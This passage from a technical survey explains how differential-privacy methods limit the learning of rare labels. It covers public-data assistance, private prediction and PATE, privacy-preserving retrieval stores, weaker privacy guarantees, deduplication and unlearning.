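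The learner uses the public examples to reduce the class to a finite list. In the wing-length task, the public wing lengths are the candidate cut-offs, and the exponential mechanism chooses among them using the private, labelled birds. Getting within 1 percentage point of the best cut-off's accuracy takes on the order of 100 public birds and 10,000 private ones, even if there are infinitely many possible cut-offs.

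For any class with infinite Littlestone dimension, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/alpha public examples, even if those examples are labelled. An adversary can confine the hard part of the problem to a share of the data proportional to alpha. A much smaller public sample would probably miss that share, leaving the learner with a problem that no number of private examples can solve. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound of order v/alpha for combinations of v thresholds. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) shows that on the order of 1/alpha public examples are enough when v is fixed and the learner may output any rule.

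A small public sample thus makes thresholds learnable, but it does not supply the labels of rare species. If N subpopulations have unrelated labels, v is at least N, and the theorem requires about N/alpha² private examples. A learner with that many examples would have few singletons unless the tail were very long.

### Releasing answers instead of a model

A company can keep its model on its own servers and release only the model's answers. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) applies differential privacy to these answers. Its basic method splits the sample into separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each, and takes a noisy vote among the models. Each record is in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

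For a single query, this removes some of the obstacles to private learning. The number of examples needed is of order v/(epsilon × alpha), ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the Littlestone dimension. For thresholds, Dwork and Feldman's bound implies that about 1,300 examples are enough to keep the error below 10 per cent at epsilon = 1, however many possible cut-offs there are.

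Keeping the model hidden and releasing only its answers also removes the limit on storing whole examples. In next-symbol prediction with 1,000-bit strings, a released model with epsilon = 8 loses at least 0.7 percentage points of accuracy because it cannot store enough bits. A hidden model can store every record, compute the best answer to one query and flip that answer with probability 1/(e^8 + 1). This satisfies epsilon = 8 and adds at most about 0.03 percentage points of error.

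The limit on labels remains because Theorem 4.8 applies even to a single prediction. For example, if 250 models vote on a label and just one of them trained on the only shoebill photograph, noise that hides any one model's vote also hides that model's vote for "shoebill".

In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), "teacher" models train on separate parts of the private data and vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples. A "student" model, which developers can release, then trains on those labels. The privacy loss stops growing once the labelling is finished. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) improved the method by withholding a label unless the winning vote count, plus noise, reaches a threshold, because labels without a clear majority cause more privacy loss and are more likely to be wrong.

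Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on images of 150 typographic symbols, using 5,000 teachers with about 13,000 images each. The student reached 75.5 per cent accuracy at epsilon = 2.03, compared with 82.2 per cent without privacy. The threshold was 1,000 votes, so about 1,000 teachers had to recognise a symbol from their own data for it to have an even chance of being labelled correctly. The test also left out part of the tail, because they had discarded classes with few images, most of which were mislabelled. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) shows that PATE can make accuracy differ between groups.

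If a company answers new queries indefinitely, the privacy loss keeps growing. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) cites algorithms whose training sample must grow as √m to answer m queries. It also proves that a predictor answering forever from its original sample alone is subject to the same limits as a released private model.

Naor and colleagues' predictor avoids these limits by also learning from the queries. It answers a batch of queries by a private vote among its models, relabels them to fit some rule in the class, and trains the next set of models on them. The first sample must contain on the order of v² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so that each batch is larger than the last. For thresholds, a fixed number of labelled examples is enough even on an infinite domain. The privacy guarantee covers the people who submit queries as well as those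 in the training data. However, the predictor is accurate only if the queries come from the same source as the training sample. Naor and colleagues point out that the hidden model may memorise its data, as the tasks of Brown and colleagues require, though it still can't reveal a label that depends on one record.

In practice, hiding the model often brings no advantage. The first experimental comparison, *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten, 2020), found that private training beat private prediction in a wide range of settings. For language models, *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that private fine-tuning incurs a privacy loss once, while private prediction incurs one for every token. If these losses are simply added, 500 tokens at an epsilon of 0.02 each give a total epsilon of 10. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*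 (2026) notes that answers cause little privacy loss when several models agree, but models trained on separate data will rarely agree on a name that only one of them has seen.

### Keeping records in a searchable store

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model's weights then don't need to contain facts such as the year a village bridge opened. If someone asks the developer to remove the page that gives the year, deleting it from the store keeps it out of all later answers without retraining, although earlier answers and other copies remain.

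The program can also check which documents each user is allowed to see. If the model was not trained on a record and the record is never used to answer a particular user, the answers that user gets reveal nothing about it. This protects the record from that user more strongly than any epsilon above zero, but the user also gets no benefit from it. With access control, the conflict becomes a choice about which users may learn a rare fact.

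Users with access to the store get answers that are not differentially private. The store works like the nearest-neighbour rule, because the answer gives the year only if the page is in the store. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a mechanism to prevent this. It generates a separate response from each retrieved document and privately extracts a few keywords from the whole set of responses. Because no single document can have much influence on the result, a fact that appears in only one will usually be lost.

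Each private search also adds to the total privacy loss. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026) proposes creating a private version of the store once, with a fixed epsilon. Any number of searches of that version then adds no further privacy loss, but the private version can no longer reliably reproduce rare facts.

In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) apply the same random projection to the numerical representations of documents and queries. This made extraction attacks much less successful and gave better answers than formally private methods did. But they showed protection only against the attacks they tried. The projection also preserves similarities, so a question about the bridge should still retrieve the one page that mentions it.

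### Weaker or differently aimed guarantees

Label-only privacy protects the labels but treats the photographs as public. A model can therefore store whole photographs, which removes the limit on whole examples but leaves the photographs exposed. Theorem 4.8 requires only that the labels be private, so the accuracy limit on rare labels stays the same.

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) lets developers choose which features of a record to protect. In its experiments on a table of purchases, the labels and 100 of the 600 features are public. Theorem 4.8 does not apply when the labels are public, but anyone may then learn them. In the paper's image experiments, a blurred version of each picture is public, so the guarantee does not hide anything still recognisable after blurring.

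Developers could also give people different levels of protection. Feldman suggests using a different privacy parameter for each subgroup, if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk. With ten equally likely labels, raising epsilon from 1 to 4 raises the highest possible accuracy on singletons from 23 to 86 per cent. But it also lets an attacker who starts at even odds become 98 per cent certain that a record was in the sample. The people with the rarest records would therefore get the weakest protection. Developers would have to set the levels without looking at the private data, since a level based on how rare a record is could reveal that it is rare.

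Another option is to protect only designated text, such as account numbers. Two samples then count as neighbours if they differ only in that text. The model may memorise the bridge's opening year but not an account number. Everything outside the designated text is unprotected, including account numbers that the filter misses and ordinary details that together identify someone.

A guarantee against reconstruction aims only to stop an attacker from reproducing a record, not from finding out whether the record was in the sample. This weaker aim can still allow a model to learn rare labels. At epsilon = 8, a model can learn one of ten labels from a single record almost perfectly, yet an attacker has almost no chance of extracting a long random number. However, that level gives almost no protection against finding out whether a person's record was in the sample, which matters if the sample consists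 of patients with one disease. Short secrets such as PINs are also at risk. Even this weaker aim may conflict with accuracy on tasks where an accurate model must store most of an example.

Some privacy guarantees depend on assumptions about the data or the attacker. PAC privacy, for example, limits what an attacker can infer about data drawn from a specified random source. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) uses it to add less noise when predictions would change little with a different sample. The prediction for a lone shoebill depends on the sample, so this approach reduces noise least for the labels that need memorising. Its guarantee also does not cover every possible record.

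*Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) considers an attacker who has obtained part of the dataset. If that part contains few smokers, publishing the overall proportion of smokers reveals that many of the remaining people smoke. Differential privacy does not prevent this inference. The paper's guarantee neither implies differential privacy nor follows from it, so meeting it would not by itself protect a singleton.

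### Deduplication and unlearning

Removing repeated copies from the training data reduces verbatim recall of popular passages. It also makes a guarantee for one record more meaningful, because copies of a person's text no longer count as separate records. But a singleton has no copies to remove, so deduplication doesn't make its label any easier to learn privately. Deduplication can even create singletons. When a passage has five copies, removing one barely changes the model, but when only one copy is left, the model can learn the passage's contents only from that copy. Removing different photographs of the same species because they look alike would also discard examples that make memorisation less necessary.

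Unlearning aims to turn a trained model into one that was never trained on a particular record. Under Feldman's definition of label memorisation, perfect unlearning lowers the probability of predicting the record's label by exactly its memorisation score. A model that unlearns the only shoebill photograph in its training data also loses the ability to recognise other shoebills, which was the reason for memorising the photograph.

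Removing one example hardly affects overall accuracy, but the effects of many removals add up. In the Zipf case with 50,000 examples and ten labels, unlearning one singleton adds about 0.0008 percentage points of expected error, unlearning 1,000 adds about 0.85, and unlearning all 8,500 adds the full 7.2. If an unlearned model still recognises shoebills, either other data supplied the label or the unlearning was incomplete.

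Unlearning also protects only the people who ask for it. If a sample contains two shoebill photographs and the owner of one has it removed, the other becomes a singleton, and its memorisation score under the nearest-neighbour rule rises from 0 to 1.
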